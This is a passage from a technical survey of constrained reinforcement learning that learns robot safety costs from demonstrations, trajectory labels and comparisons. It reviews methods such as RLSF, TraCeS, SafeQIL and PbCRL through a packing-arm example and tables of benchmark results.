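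*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later paper by the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues), gives an example in which no fixed weight solves this problem. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. If time in the two areas earns less than time in between, the robot visits them too rarely. If it earns more, the robot can stay in one area permanently. If it earns the same, every way of dividing the time scores equally well. The researchers instead keep adjusting the multipliers while the robot works and give the policy their current values as an extra input. To do this, the robot must measure each requirement separately as it works, which a single combined reward doesn't allow.

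When the physics are uncertain, the penalised and constrained problems can have different optimal values. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which one of the probabilities that govern the robot's surroundings can lie anywhere between two bounds. The two optimal values differ in this example, and they become equal when the bounds coincide.

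These exceptions do little to weaken the case for one reward when the robot has a single task, a limit above 0 and reasonably predictable surroundings. A suitable weight usually exists, although it is still hard to find, as Ray and colleagues noted.

### The same weight in a new task

Suppose the packing line switches to a product for which every return is five times as large. The three policies now have returns of 50, 40 and 25, and their costs stay the same. At the old weight of 30 they score 44, 38.5 and 25, so the arm takes the direct path and incurs four times the permitted cost. A learner using the original cost and limit would still choose the detour, because it would keep raising the multiplier until it passed 66.7, above which the detour scores higher than the direct path.

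An engineer could solve this particular case by rescaling the returns before applying the weight, but that doesn't solve the problem in general. If the detour is much longer in the new task, the returns might be 20, 8 and 5. Halving them brings the highest back to 10, and the scores at weight 30 are then 4, 2.5 and 2.5. The arm again takes the direct path, whereas with the limit it would take the detour.

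With a reward learned from overall comparisons, the engineer may not have a separate safety weight to adjust. The model produces one number for each step, and a total of 6.5 could mean a return of 8 with a safety penalty of 1.5, or a return of 6.5 with no penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on learning from demonstrations, similarly argues that a reward can teach safety by penalising unsafe behaviour, but that efficient transfer to new tasks requires modelling safety explicitly.

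The company could also collect new comparisons and relearn the whole reward for every product. If 700 answers take less than an hour, this may be less work than maintaining a separate cost function. It is a serious option when the risks are visible and common, but much less attractive when they are rare, because the new comparisons would have to include enough near misses to teach the model about those risks again.

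### Constraint learning without the multiplier

The strongest evidence against special methods for learning constraints comes from demonstrations rather than comparisons. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Its constrained version assumes that the task reward is known and infers the constraint that the expert was obeying. For example, if a packer always steers boxes around a corner of the bench even though the straight path is quicker, there is probably a reason to avoid that corner.

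Earlier methods did this with three nested loops. The innermost trained a policy, the next adjusted the multiplier, and the outermost adjusted the cost. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the middle loop is unnecessary. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 30 has the same effect as a cost of 30 with a multiplier of 1, so a network that can output costs of any size can learn a cost that already includes the multiplier. They prove that the problems with and without a separate multiplier are equivalent whenever multiplying an allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one.

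Their method alternates between two steps. It trains the policy on reward minus learned cost, then raises the cost where the policy goes and lowers it where the expert goes. An improved version, IRL-Plus, adds three things:

- a penalty that keeps the cost near zero on the expert's own path
- separate predictions of future reward and future cost
- periodic resets of the last layer of the network that predicts future cost

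The researchers tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, including a four-legged walker and a swimmer, whose hidden constraints were mostly limits on horizontal position. They compared it with MECL, a standard method that keeps the multiplier, on two measures: the percentage of runs with any violation and the reward earned before the first violation. They trained each method five times per robot, for five million steps each time. Across the five robots, IRL-Plus earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of them. Results for individual robots were noisier. On three of the five, at least one version of the simpler method clearly earned more reward at a comparable violation rate, and on the other two the differences were within the margin of error.

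They also gave both methods demonstrations from a simulated running robot, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of them. Both methods kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%.

Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude from this that the simpler approach is always better. The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments also involve no comparisons or safety labels, and a fixed boundary on the floor is much simpler than a moving co-worker.

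The method is given the task reward and learns only the cost, so the two remain separate throughout. The result therefore doesn't support a single fused reward in the way it may seem to. The method removes the multiplier only during learning. For a new task, Hugessen and colleagues say that the learned cost should go back into a constrained problem with a new multiplier. The method recovers the cost only up to a scale factor, so a limit of 0.05 on it has no fixed meaning, although a limit of 0 does.

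Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied transferring the penalty to the new task as a fixed correction to the reward instead. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they confirm that learning such a correction takes fewer samples. Their upper bound for learning a separate cost is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, though the real difference may be far smaller because these are only upper bounds. In a new environment, however, larger rewards or different physics can cancel out the correction and make the policy unsafe, much as happened with the weight of 30. They prove that a transferred cost still protects the critical regions that the two environments share. Both papers therefore favour a separate cost when the task changes,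 and they differ mainly on how to learn it.

### SafeQIL: treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) combine task reward and safety in one *Q value*, a prediction of the total future score after taking an action in a given state. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, has no explicit cost or limit.

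A separate network estimates the probability p that a state resembles those in the human demonstrations. Leaving out some details, the score for a step is

p × task reward + (1 − p) × log p

With a task reward of 1, a step scores about 0.89 in a familiar state (p = 0.9) and about −1.97 in an unfamiliar one (p = 0.1). A further rule discourages the Q value in an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a matching state in the demonstrations. Without it, a large predicted reward could lead the robot into places the demonstrator never went.

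A person steered the robot with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with zero cost. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL, which learns an explicit constraint, and with SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that ignores safety. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for circling but must stay inside a boundary. Each entry gives average reward, then average cost.

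| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC. Its cost still exceeded the usual limit of 25 in every task, and it earned negative reward in Button and Push. In Circle, VICRL earned a similar reward with less than a fifth of SafeQIL's cost. But it was less safe than SAC in Goal, and it did the task even worse than SafeQIL in Button and Push. Each method had three training runs, so some of these averages are unreliable. For example, SafeQIL's cost in Button had a standard deviation of 73, larger than its average.

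The person did better than SafeQIL on both measures in three of the four tasks, so there was a safe and productive way to do them, but 40 examples were not enough for the algorithm to find it. Part of the reason may be that SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar behaviour even when it is safe. If every demonstrator happened to carry boxes around the left side of an empty bench, SafeQIL would penalise going around the right side.

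Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned the settings of all the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and true cost. That is possible in a simulator, but a company with only demonstrations has no true cost to tune against. If the trained arm passes too close to the co-worker, the company has no safety limit to lower, so it would have to record more demonstrations or change the algorithm's settings, and then train again. A study of driving has compared people's overall preferences with separate safety labels, but none of these experiments does.

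## Labelling whole trajectories safe or unsafe: RLSF and TraCeS

A supervisor who compares two deliveries overall has to weigh speed against safety in one judgement. It is simpler to let the engineers define the task reward and ask the supervisor only whether each run was safe. But an "unsafe" label applies to the whole run. If a delivery takes 1,000 steps and the arm was too close to the co-worker's hands in four of them, the label doesn't show which four, and the training algorithm still needs a cost for each step.

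Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), works in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of runs, and an evaluator labels some of them. A neural network then learns from all the labels so far to assign each step a cost of 0 or 1. Finally, PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy using the learned cost and a known safety limit.

### Why a single "unsafe" teaches so little

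For every step, the network estimates the probability p that the step is safe. Since one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe, these probabilities multiply:

P(segment is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the network gives every step a 0.99 probability of being safe. The product of these probabilities is 0.90 for ten steps, 0.37 for a hundred and about 0.00004 for a thousand. The network therefore predicts that the thousand-step run is almost certainly unsafe, even though each step scored 0.99.

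The usual way to train it would be the negative-logarithm penalty from reward learning. The penalty is about 10 if the evaluator marks the 1,000-step run safe, but only 0.00004 if the evaluator marks it unsafe. With a penalty that small, training hardly changes the score of any step, including the four that caused the unsafe label. When Chirra and colleagues tried this penalty on whole trajectories, the gradients, which determine how far training adjusts the network, quickly vanished or exploded.

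A reward model avoids this collapse because it adds up the scores for each step instead of multiplying them, so the same change to any one of 1,000 steps has the same effect on the total. Credit assignment is a problem in both cases, but it is harder with this kind of safety label because a single bad step makes the whole trajectory unsafe, even if the other 999 are good.

### Copying the label onto every step

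The unstable part of the penalty is the expression for an unsafe segment, 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ, which is the probability that *at least one* step is unsafe. RLSF replaces it with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the probability that *all* of them are. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

penalty for an unsafe segment = −log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂) − … − log(1 − pₙ)

penalty for a safe segment = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ

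Each step now has its own term, the same one it would have if the evaluator had labelled that step alone. In practice, RLSF splits the segments into steps, gives each step its segment's label, and trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on the steps in random order. The new penalty is called a *surrogate loss* because it stands in for the original. It is never smaller than the original, since the chance that all the steps are unsafe can't exceed the chance that at least one is. Reducing the surrogate therefore lowers the upper limit on the original penalty.

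Many of the copied labels are wrong. In the delivery above, 996 harmless steps receive the label "unsafe". Chirra and colleagues explain in their conference slides why the classifier can cope: over many runs, a harmless step receives both labels, while a truly unsafe step only ever receives one. The score that minimises the surrogate loss is a simple fraction:

score of a step = appearances in safe segments ÷ all appearances

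RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if its score is below one half.

Suppose the gripper closes on a box at the conveyor, well away from anybody, in ten labelled trajectories. In six of them, the arm later passes too close to the co-worker. The score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, so RLSF marks closing the gripper as unsafe. If the arm had passed too close in only four of the ten, the score would be 0.6 and the same movement would count as safe. Whether RLSF marks the movement as safe thus depends on what the policy happened to do afterwards.

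In theory, the opposite mistake, treating an unsafe step as safe, can't happen. Every segment with a truly unsafe step is labelled unsafe, so that step scores 0 and gets a cost of 1. The learned total cost is therefore at least as high as the true total, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

This caution can keep a robot from doing its task. Suppose gripping and lifting a box takes 30 steps, all wrongly marked unsafe, and the safety limit is 20 unsafe steps. Every delivery then exceeds the limit, and the arm can comply only by leaving the boxes alone. The same error does much less harm in a learned reward. If every delivery loses the same 30 points, the best delivery still scores highest, whereas meeting a safety limit depends on the absolute total.

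### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires every combination of state and action to appear in the labelled data, because the score of a missing combination is 0 ÷ 0. An arm with continuous joint angles almost never repeats a state exactly, so a neural network has to estimate the missing scores from similar states. If the arm reaches a dangerous posture unlike anything the evaluator has seen, the network may well classify it as safe. The proof also requires correct labels. A supervisor who overlooks a collision puts an unsafe step into a "safe" segment, which raises that step's score above 0.

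According to the slides, every safe step must also be labelled safe at least once, which only one-step segments guarantee. With the threshold at one half, one safe label isn't enough to keep a step from being given a cost. The closing gripper had four safe labels and was still given one.

Overestimates of cost are also harder to correct than underestimates. The policy visits regions where the learned cost is too low, and the evaluator's labels then raise the estimate. But the policy avoids regions where the cost is too high, so the evaluator provides no new labels there. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the latest 100,000 labelled steps, about two rounds of data, their policies became overly cautious. The researchers suspect that this lack of new labels, together with forgetting, was the cause.

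They also tried to offset the bias by raising the safety limit. In the Circle task with the car, larger increases gave better performance. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, and nobody can measure the bias without knowing the true cost.

### How close RLSF came to a known cost

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios, using simulated feedback throughout. The table shows eight of the tasks. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged running and walking robots with a speed limit. For the first four tasks, the safety limit is 0 and the second number in each entry is the percentage of steps with a violation. For Goal and Push, the second number is the total cost, and the limits are 40 and 35.

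| Task | Steps per label | True cost known, best run | RLSF, average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Point robot | 500 | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% |
| Circle, car | 500 | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.1% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,947 / 0.2% | 2,783 / 0.1% |
| Goal, Point robot | 1 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 |
| Goal, car | 1 | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 |
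| Push, Point robot | 1 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 |
| Push, car | 1 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 |

RLSF reached roughly 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run's return in seven of the eleven tasks. Its violations were mostly close to those of PPO-Lagrangian, which was trained with the true cost, and the two methods were about equally safe in the driving scenarios. RLSF did poorly on Push, where it earned half of PPO-Lagrangian's return or less.

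The paper also compares RLSF with two methods that imitate approved trajectories instead of giving each step a cost. In the Circle task with the Point robot, where every method received one label per trajectory, these two methods violated the boundary in 35% and 11% of steps, against 1.9% for RLSF. This is good evidence that estimating the cost of individual steps helps reduce violations. The comparison in Goal and Push is less informative because RLSF received a label for every step in those tasks, while the other two methods received only one per trajectory.

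### The obstacle tasks used a label for every step

Those step labels limit what we can conclude from the results in the lower half of the table. When a segment is one step long, there is no credit to assign, so the surrogate loss equals the original loss and the bias disappears. Li and colleagues describe the method as using trajectory-level feedback in simple tasks and state-level feedback in complex ones.

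Chirra and colleagues give different reasons for using short segments in the obstacle tasks and in driving. The obstacles in Goal and Push are small, and the robot touches them only briefly, so when a whole run is labelled unsafe, almost all of its steps are harmless and get the wrong label. When the researchers tried longer segments in Goal, the learned cost was much too high and performance fell significantly. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so dangerous that the evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, leaving the classifier with no safe examples to learn from.

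The tasks that worked with one label per trajectory are also easier because their cost depends on a single number, either a position or a speed, so the network has to find only one threshold. The packing arm is more like Goal and Push, because contact with a hand is brief and whether a posture is dangerous depends on where both the arm and the hand are.

Labelling every step takes far more work than labelling whole trajectories. For Goal with the Point robot, the script labelled an average of 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. A person who labelled one step per second would need three months without a break. Marking only the start and end of each contact would be quicker, but someone would still have to watch all 7,892 runs closely. The tasks with whole-trajectory labels needed about 650 to 4,200 labels. If the robot takes twenty steps a second, a 1,000-step run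 lasts 50 seconds, so 4,200 runs take about 58 hours to watch. A company could afford that for a robot it plans to sell in large numbers.

### Which runs the evaluator sees

RLSF reduces the labelling effort by showing the evaluator only unfamiliar runs. It converts each state into a short code of plus and minus signs, so that similar states usually get the same code. A state is new if its code hasn't yet appeared in the labelled data, and a run goes to the evaluator if it contains enough new states. This assumes that the classifier is most likely to be wrong about situations it has never seen, and in a test by Chirra and colleagues it was less accurate on unfamiliar runs. As the policy stabilises, the evaluator gets fewer runs to label, without anyone having to set a schedule.

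In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 label requests on average. The researchers allowed the alternatives 2,000 labels, either for random runs or for the runs the classifier was least certain about. All the alternatives did worse, although each result is an average of only three training runs. On a packing line, the rule can miss a rare mistake in a familiar-looking run, because nobody reviews a run that contains no new states.

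The researchers also reused the learned cost on another robot. They trained the cost network on data from the simple Point robot, using only the sensor readings about obstacles, boundaries and goals, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo without any new labels. In the Goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. These results are similar, but Doggo barely did the task in either case (the Point robot earns about 25), so this is a weak test of the transferred cost. A heavier robot may also need a larger safe distance because it takes longer to stop.

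### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF requires a known limit and an evaluator who objects to any unsafe step. A real supervisor may tolerate a few light touches but not many, and may be unable to say how many are too many.

*TraCeS* addresses this case. Siow Meng Low and Akshat Kumar first released it in 2025 and published a revised version with Ze Gong in 2026. It assumes that a hidden total builds up during a run and that the supervisor rejects the run once the total passes a hidden limit. It also assumes that later good behaviour can't undo a violation.

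Labels of this kind can't determine both the cost and the limit. Suppose the true limit is 20 and two runs have total costs of 18 and 27, so the supervisor accepts the first and rejects the second. Adding 100 to all three numbers gives a limit of 120 and totals of 118 and 127, and the labels stay the same. Doubling all three wouldn't change the labels either. More labels can't settle which version is right, because every version fits all of them.

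Rewards have the same freedom, but it usually does no harm there because the policy is trained only to get the highest total. It can do harm with a limit. Suppose the true limit is 20 and all the training runs last 1,000 steps. The network can add 0.1 to the cost of each step, which raises every total by 100 and the learned limit to 120. If the arm later learns to deliver a box in 500 steps, its total rises by only 50. A delivery with a true cost of 70 then has a learned cost of 120 and passes, although it is over the true limit.

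The researchers built a simple baseline that estimates a cost for each step and a limit at the same time. They suggest that this ambiguity contributed to the baseline's erratic results. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, its final policies had an average cost of 284 against a true limit of 25.

### A safety score for each step

TraCeS estimates neither the hidden cost nor the hidden limit. Its network predicts the probability that the supervisor would still accept the run so far. This number always lies between 0 and 1, so it has no arbitrary scale. The score of a step is the factor by which the probability changes when the run continues through that step:

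| Step | Probability that the run is still acceptable | Factor | Cost = −log(factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The four factors multiply to 0.39, the probability that the whole run is safe, and nearly all the cost falls on step 3. A violation can't be undone, so this probability never rises during a run. Every factor is therefore at most 1, and every cost is at least 0.

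The network keeps a memory of the run so far, whereas RLSF scores each step using only the current state and action. This matters when the supervisor tolerates a certain amount of contact. If twenty touches are acceptable, a perfect network would give the first twenty a cost of 0 and put the entire cost on the twenty-first, even if that touch looks exactly like the others. In the experiments, the learned cost tended to peak around when the true total crossed the limit. The policy also receives the memory as an input, so it can act more cautiously once it has used most of its allowance. The paper presents these costs as useful for control, not as estimates of the true costs.

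TraCeS multiplies probabilities over a whole run, which made training unstable for RLSF. To keep training stable, TraCeS computes the product as a sum of logarithms and stops any single logarithm from falling below −7. The timing of the labels probably helps too. In the main experiments, the script labelled a run every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in the shorter tasks, according to whether the total so far was still within the limit. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the product over the first 20 steps is 0.82, which is still far enough from zero to learn from.

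A 1,000-step run therefore comes with fifty labels rather than one. Since a rejected run stays rejected, a person could supply all fifty by marking when the run became unacceptable, to the nearest 20 steps. This is much less work than judging 1,000 separate steps, but the person has to notice when they stopped finding the run acceptable.

### Turning the probability into a constraint

The engineer chooses how often runs should be acceptable, for instance 90% of the time. If p is the predicted probability that a run is acceptable, the average of p over many runs must be at least 0.9. Standard algorithms can't use the requirement in this form because they need a sum over steps, and p is a product.

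Logarithms solve this at the price of a stricter rule. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so it is enough to require:

average over runs of (log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ) ≥ log 0.9

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the factors from the table. Reversing the signs gives an ordinary constrained Markov decision process in which the expected total cost may not exceed −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The hidden limit no longer appears in the problem, so PPO-Lagrangian can train the policy.

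Suppose nine runs in ten have a probability of 1 and the tenth has a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.901, which meets the original requirement. The average logarithm is −0.46, far below −0.105, so the policy fails the new rule. It would pass only if such bad runs made up no more than about 2.3% of the total. The error is again on the cautious side, if the network's predictions are right.

Discounting breaks this guarantee. For continuing tasks, *TraCeS* discounts later costs, with a listed discount factor of 0.99 per step. Every logarithm in the sum is zero or negative, so shrinking it moves the sum towards zero and makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose the only bad step in every run is step 500, which cuts the probability of acceptance from 1 to 0.01. Its cost is 4.6 without discounting, but 4.6 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.03, with it. That is below the limit of 0.105, so the policy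 would pass a test meant to require 90% acceptable runs even though only 1% of its runs are acceptable.

It is better to apply the limit to the undiscounted sum than to tighten it to match the smallest discount weight. Tightening would restore the guarantee, but the limit for a 1,000-step run would be about 0.000005, which is far too strict. The software may already use the undiscounted sum. TraCeS extends a code library called OmniSafe, which adjusts the multiplier by the mean cost of an episode minus the limit, according to its documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier*. If TraCeS keeps this rule and uses undiscounted episode costs, the multiplier still enforces the intended limit, and discounting only makes the policy slower to learn from violations late in a run.

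### How well TraCeS works

The researchers tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks, each with a true limit of 25 that they withheld from TraCeS. Each entry below gives the average reward and cost over eight training runs. Ant is a four-legged robot with a speed limit.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian (knows cost and limit) | RLSF (knows limit) | Simple baseline (knows neither) | TraCeS (knows neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
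| Circle, Point robot | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Circle, car | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

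*TraCeS* reports an average cost below the limit of 25 in all twelve tasks, which is impressive for a method that is given neither the cost nor the limit. But on Walker2d, at least one of the eight training runs must have produced a policy above the limit, because the average cost was 24.1 and the standard deviation of 3.9 is too large for all eight to have stayed within 25.

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight tasks that both methods attempted, but RLSF earned more at a much lower cost on the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. RLSF had an advantage because it was given the limit, but the labels put it at a disadvantage. It assumes that a run labelled safe contains no unsafe steps, whereas the script labelled a run safe as long as its total cost stayed within the limit. Unsafe steps could therefore be labelled safe, which invalidates the reasoning behind RLSF's guarantee.

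Most policies needed between 2,600 and 6,500 labelled runs, not counting a stored dataset that the researchers first used to prepare the network. With only 1,000 labelled runs, the average cost stayed below the limit of 25 in all twelve tasks, but the reward on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657. TraCeS selects runs for labelling when their predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With random selection, Hopper and one other task exceeded the limit. When the researchers repeated four tasks without the stored dataset, all four stayed within the limit.

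Results were weaker when each run received a single label at the end, the case closest to asking "was that delivery safe?" Even with 5,000 labelled runs, only two of four tasks stayed within the limit. HalfCheetah had an average cost of 51, with a standard deviation just as large.

The paper describes the method as robust to moderate labelling errors. Results on three of the four tasks support this, with costs staying below 25 when 10% of the labels were wrong. On Hopper, however, the average cost was already 34 when 5% were wrong. A supervisor who labels deliveries all afternoon could easily get 5% of them wrong.

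In one small experiment, a human annotator judged whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. With the task reward switched off, the robot learned only from these judgements. After 100 labels, 67% of the runs with TraCeS were free of falls, compared with 50% for RLSF and 33% for the simple baseline. The experiment trained each method only three times, and the percentages varied so much between repeats that the ranking is uncertain. A fall is also much easier to recognise than an uncomfortably close pass.

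The twelve tasks involve speed limits, boundaries around a circle and boundaries along a track. None has small obstacles like those in Goal and Push, which led Chirra and colleagues to label every step. The TraCeS experiments therefore don't show whether the method's memory and fifty labels per run would be enough for such obstacles.

### Spreading one stop label over a robot arm's movements

A more recent method is closer to the case of the packing arm. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a monitor halts each run at the first unsafe step. A run has a total cost of 1 if the monitor halted it and 0 otherwise. The method learns from a fixed collection of runs, so unlike RLSF and TraCeS, it can't ask for more labels later.

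After each step of a run, their network uses the steps so far to predict the run's total cost. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.15 to 0.60 as the arm swings towards the hazard, that step gets a cost of 0.45. The last step also gets any difference between the original label and the final prediction, so the costs always add up to the label. RLSF has no such correction, and its false costs can push a run's total far above the true total.

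Because the totals don't change, Gelo and colleagues can prove that the same policies satisfy the limit before and after the redistribution. The proof holds however bad the predictions are. For example, a network that always predicts 0 leaves the whole cost on the last step, where it started. Only experiments can therefore show whether the cost lands on the right steps.

They tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. Each dataset had 5,000 runs labelled by a script. Violations fell roughly fivefold, and the loss of reward was not statistically significant. The arm result is encouraging because the method had only one stop per run to learn from. But the researchers tried several safety limits for each method and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations. Choosing that policy on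 a real arm would require running all the candidates and counting their violations.

The danger zone was also much simpler than a co-worker's moving hands. Gelo and colleagues point out that their costs reflect statistical association, so the costs identify risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. If the arm tends to hit people when the conveyor runs fast, the network may assign a high cost to a fast conveyor, which the arm can't control.

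## Comparing trajectories: why the order of risks does not give their size

A yes-or-no label marks a delivery as unsafe whether the arm goes slightly over the safety limit or pins the co-worker's hand to the bench. Comparisons supply some of the missing detail, because a supervisor who watches two runs can pick the safer one. With enough comparisons, a model can rank all the runs from safest to most dangerous. But the safety limit applies to the average cost, which can't be calculated from a ranking alone.

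### One bad delivery in ten

Suppose the arm makes ten deliveries. Nine have a true cost of 5. In the tenth, the gripper catches on the co-worker's sleeve, and the true cost is 200. The average is 24.5, which is over the limit of 20, so the policy has to change.

Suppose a cost model learned from feedback gives the first nine deliveries their correct cost of 5 but gives the tenth a cost of 30. The model matches every comparison, because the tenth delivery still has the highest cost. It also matches every safety label, because 30 is over the limit and 5 is under it. But the average cost is 7.5, so training would lower the multiplier and let the arm take more risks. Any learned cost between 20 and 155 for the tenth delivery leads to the same mistake.

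The exact size of rewards matters less, because shifting or rescaling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. But with a fixed cost limit of 20, halving every cost would lower the average for the policy above from 24.5 to 12.25, and it would pass. Knowing the limit isn't enough, since the model in the example has the correct one and still fails.

The uneven stretching of the scale in this example can also mislead a reward learner. Suppose a more cautious policy has a cost of 10 in every delivery. It is safer than the fast policy, but the faulty model ranks it as more dangerous because it gives the fast policy an average cost of only 7.5. If the cautious policy instead has a cost of 4, the faulty model ranks the two correctly, and a learner that only had to find the safer policy would choose well. A learner with a limit of 20 would still accept the fast policy, because 7.5 is below the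 limit. Errors in rewards and costs both matter when they reverse the order of two policies, but an error in a cost also matters when it moves a single policy's average across the limit.

### Why more comparisons don't correct the error

The Bradley-Terry penalty is almost zero once the model clearly ranks two runs in the right order. With learned costs of 30 and 5, the gap is 25, and the penalty for a correct prediction is about 0.00000000001. Raising the 30 to its true value of 200 could reduce the penalty by no more than that, so training barely pushes the cost upward. Safety labels don't help much either. Li and colleagues treat a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies on the limit. In the faulty model, the tenth delivery is 10 above the limit, so the penalty from its label is only about 0.00005.

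In principle, people's choices can reveal how much two runs differ in cost, because people answer less consistently when the runs are nearly equal. With many answers about the same pair, one could use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the gap from the share of people who chose each run. This stops working for large gaps, because hardly anyone would call the delivery with the caught sleeve the safer one, whether its cost was 30 or 200.

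A script that always picks the run with the lower true cost gives no information about the size of the gap, because its answers are the same for a gap of 1 and a gap of 100. Li and colleagues use scripted labels in their robot and driving experiments and assume that feedback contains no mistakes. Their tests are therefore somewhat harder for the standard formula than tests with real people might be, at least where the gaps are small.

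### Collisions that lead to more collisions

The error matters mainly when costs are spread unevenly around their average. Li and colleagues argue that they usually are, because one unsafe event tends to cause others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position a moment later. An arm that snags a sleeve stays in contact until somebody frees it, and each time step of contact adds to the cost. Most runs therefore have a low cost and a few have a very high one.

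The paper calls such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, though statisticians usually reserve the term for quantities with no upper bound. The total cost of a 1,000-step run can't exceed 1,000 if each step has a cost of at most 1. The argument requires only that the distribution be lopsided, so that a few runs account for much of the average.

The researchers took 5,000 trajectories from the Goal task and plotted their true costs next to the estimates of three cost models. The true costs had a long right tail and an average above the limit. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave a fairly symmetric distribution with an average below the limit, so under that model the robot would have counted as safe. RLSF's estimates were much too high. The paper shows the Bradley-Terry model's symmetry in this plot but does not derive it from the formula. The vanishing penalty is a plausible cause, since without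 a penalty nothing in training spreads out the costs of the worst runs.

### The dead zone

Li and colleagues' method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), learns from comparisons and safety labels together. It fixes the learned limit at 0, so a run counts as safe if its learned total cost C is 0 or less. Its main change is to the penalty for a run that the evaluator has labelled unsafe:

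standard penalty = log(1 + exp(−C))

PbCRL penalty = log(1 + exp(δ − C))

The number δ is the width of a *dead zone* above the limit. Under the new penalty, an unsafe run starts to have less effect on training once its cost is clearly above δ, instead of clearly above 0 as under the standard penalty.

The slope of the penalty determines how hard training pushes the cost up. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 0.5, the slope is 0.38 under the standard penalty and 0.62 with a dead zone of 1. For a run with a learned cost of 5, it is 0.007 under the standard penalty and 0.018 with the dead zone. The dead zone makes the push stronger at every cost, but the push still weakens as the cost grows.

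The researchers prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than the standard penalty does. A larger share of runs therefore lies above any given positive cost, which they call a heavier tail. The theorem doesn't show that the tail has the right weight, since adding 1 to the learned cost of every unsafe run would also satisfy it. The new penalty doesn't distinguish a run with a true cost of 21 from one with a true cost of 200, so the dead zone raises the average learned cost without measuring how bad the worst runs are.

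The proof also assumes that training can adjust each run's cost separately, using only the safety-label penalty. In a neural network, the costs of all runs depend on the same weights, which the comparisons also affect.

The theorem doesn't determine the right width, so it has to be set another way. The researchers tried four widths on two tasks. Each entry gives the average reward, then the true cost.

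| Dead zone δ | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 / 28.05 | 4.15 / 42.50 |
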